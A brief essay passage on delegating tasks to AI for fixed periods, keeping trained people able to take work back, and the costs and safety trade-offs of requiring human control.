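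A provisional approach would delegate particular tasks to AI for a fixed period and require a new decision to continue. It would also need enough trained people to take the work back, since a legal right to drive is of little use if nobody has learned to drive in twenty years. Keeping those people in practice costs money, and where AI is already clearly safer, requiring human control in the meantime leads to avoidable deaths.
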